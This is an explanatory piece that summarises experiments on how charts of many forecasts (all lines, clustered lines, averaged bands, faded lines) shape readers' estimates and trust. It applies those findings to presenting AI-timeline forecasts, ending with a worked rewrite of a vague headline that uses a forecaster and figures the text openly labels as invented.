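*Striking a Balance* tested whether people should see every forecast, a selection or a summary. In the first experiment, 695 people saw real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, described only as deaths from "a type of disease". Each chart used forecasts from 24 to 44 models. Some people saw a line for every model. Others saw eight lines that a computer had picked to represent clusters of similar forecasts, and others saw a summary, such as an average with a band around it. They estimated the number of deaths in four weeks' time and then saw the true number.

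People who saw eight lines made more accurate estimates than people who saw all the lines. They were also less surprised by the true number, rating their surprise at about 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 47. The group with eight lines had taken part later and was younger than the others, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 389 new people and found the same two advantages, although the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant.

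The second experiment also tested a chart that merged similar forecasts into branching paths. Compared with people who saw every line, people who saw this chart gave ranges that contained the true number more often, partly because the ranges were wider, and the true number surprised them less. Yet they gave it the lowest trust ratings of the four charts in that experiment. A forecaster who chose the most trusted chart would therefore have rejected one that prepared people better for what happened.

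Zou and colleagues ran similar experiments with long-range climate forecasts. In the first, 440 people saw temperature forecasts up to 2099 as 22 lines, nine lines, or a shaded band with a line through the middle. They then chose the picture that best matched how the forecasts were spread out.

People who saw all 22 lines generally did best. Those who saw a band were more likely to think that most forecasts lay near the middle, even when the forecasts were evenly spread or formed two groups. They also tended to choose a lower temperature as the realistic upper limit. This comparison may have favored the lines, because the pictures in the answers were also made of lines. The study didn't measure trust or decisions.

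This result matters for AI because forecasters may fall into two camps. If half of them expect AGI around 2030 and half around 2060, a band makes 2045 look like the most likely date, though hardly anyone expects it then. A chart with one line per forecaster, tracing how the chance of AGI rises from year to year, would show the disagreement. All the lines would have to refer to the same milestone.

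Someone still has to decide which forecasters to include. The method with eight lines gives one line to each cluster, so a lone dissenter takes up as much of the chart as a large group that agrees. Fainter lines could mark forecasts that deserve less weight, but they also change how people see the range. In Zou and colleagues' second experiment (796 participants), people who saw the most extreme forecasts drawn as faint lines tended to choose a lower upper limit. Only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most people apparently took them as less plausible. Fading a line therefore helps readers when the forecast is less credible, but it misleads them if an editor did it because the forecast was unusual.

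### Rewriting "AI could match humans by 2030"

The original sentence has no probability, and "match humans" could mean almost anything. A better version, with an invented forecaster and invented numbers, might be:

> Anna Weber, who studies AI at a research institute, sees a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every desk job as well as an experienced worker by the end of 2030. She sees a 25% chance that this will first happen between 2031 and 2040, and a 45% chance that it will happen later or never. She is unsure because recent progress may not last and governments may slow it down. She will update her forecast in October 2027.

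The table gives the reason for each part. None of the experiments behind it used AI timelines.

| Part of the statement | Reason for including it | What researchers measured | Untested for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every desk job as well as an experienced worker" | People supply their own meaning when a rain forecast is unclear | Understanding | Whether readers notice the definition |
| "At some point before the end of 2030" | People tend to expect the event at the end of the period | Understanding | Whether these words prevent the mistake |
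| Chances for two periods | Climate ranges are clearer when they give both ends | Understanding | Whether periods work as well as a range of dates |
| "45% chance that it will happen later or never" | Students misread rain forecasts less when they saw the chance of no rain | Understanding | Whether this works when "no" includes "later" |
| The reason she is unsure | Explanations helped people understand uncertain climate findings | Understanding | Whether readers take the reason for an excuse |
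| Her name and job | Readers can look up her record and her interests | No direct test | Whether a name changes trust |
| The date of the next update | Changed snow forecasts lost some trust in three of four experiments | Trust | Whether advance notice reduces the loss |

The forecast gives numbers without words such as "unlikely", and they add up to 100%, so an editor could show them as a grid of 100 possible futures. The phrase "able to do" makes clear that the forecast is about what AI can do, but some readers will still expect AI to have replaced office workers by 2030. A second sentence about how quickly employers might adopt AI would help these readers, if there is room.

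The new version's main drawback is its length. It has more than 80 words, while the original has six and fits in a headline. If an editor has room for only one line, "30% chance that AI can do all desk jobs by 2030, forecaster says" keeps the milestone, the date and one probability. It leaves out the likelier outcome, so the full statement should appear directly below it.
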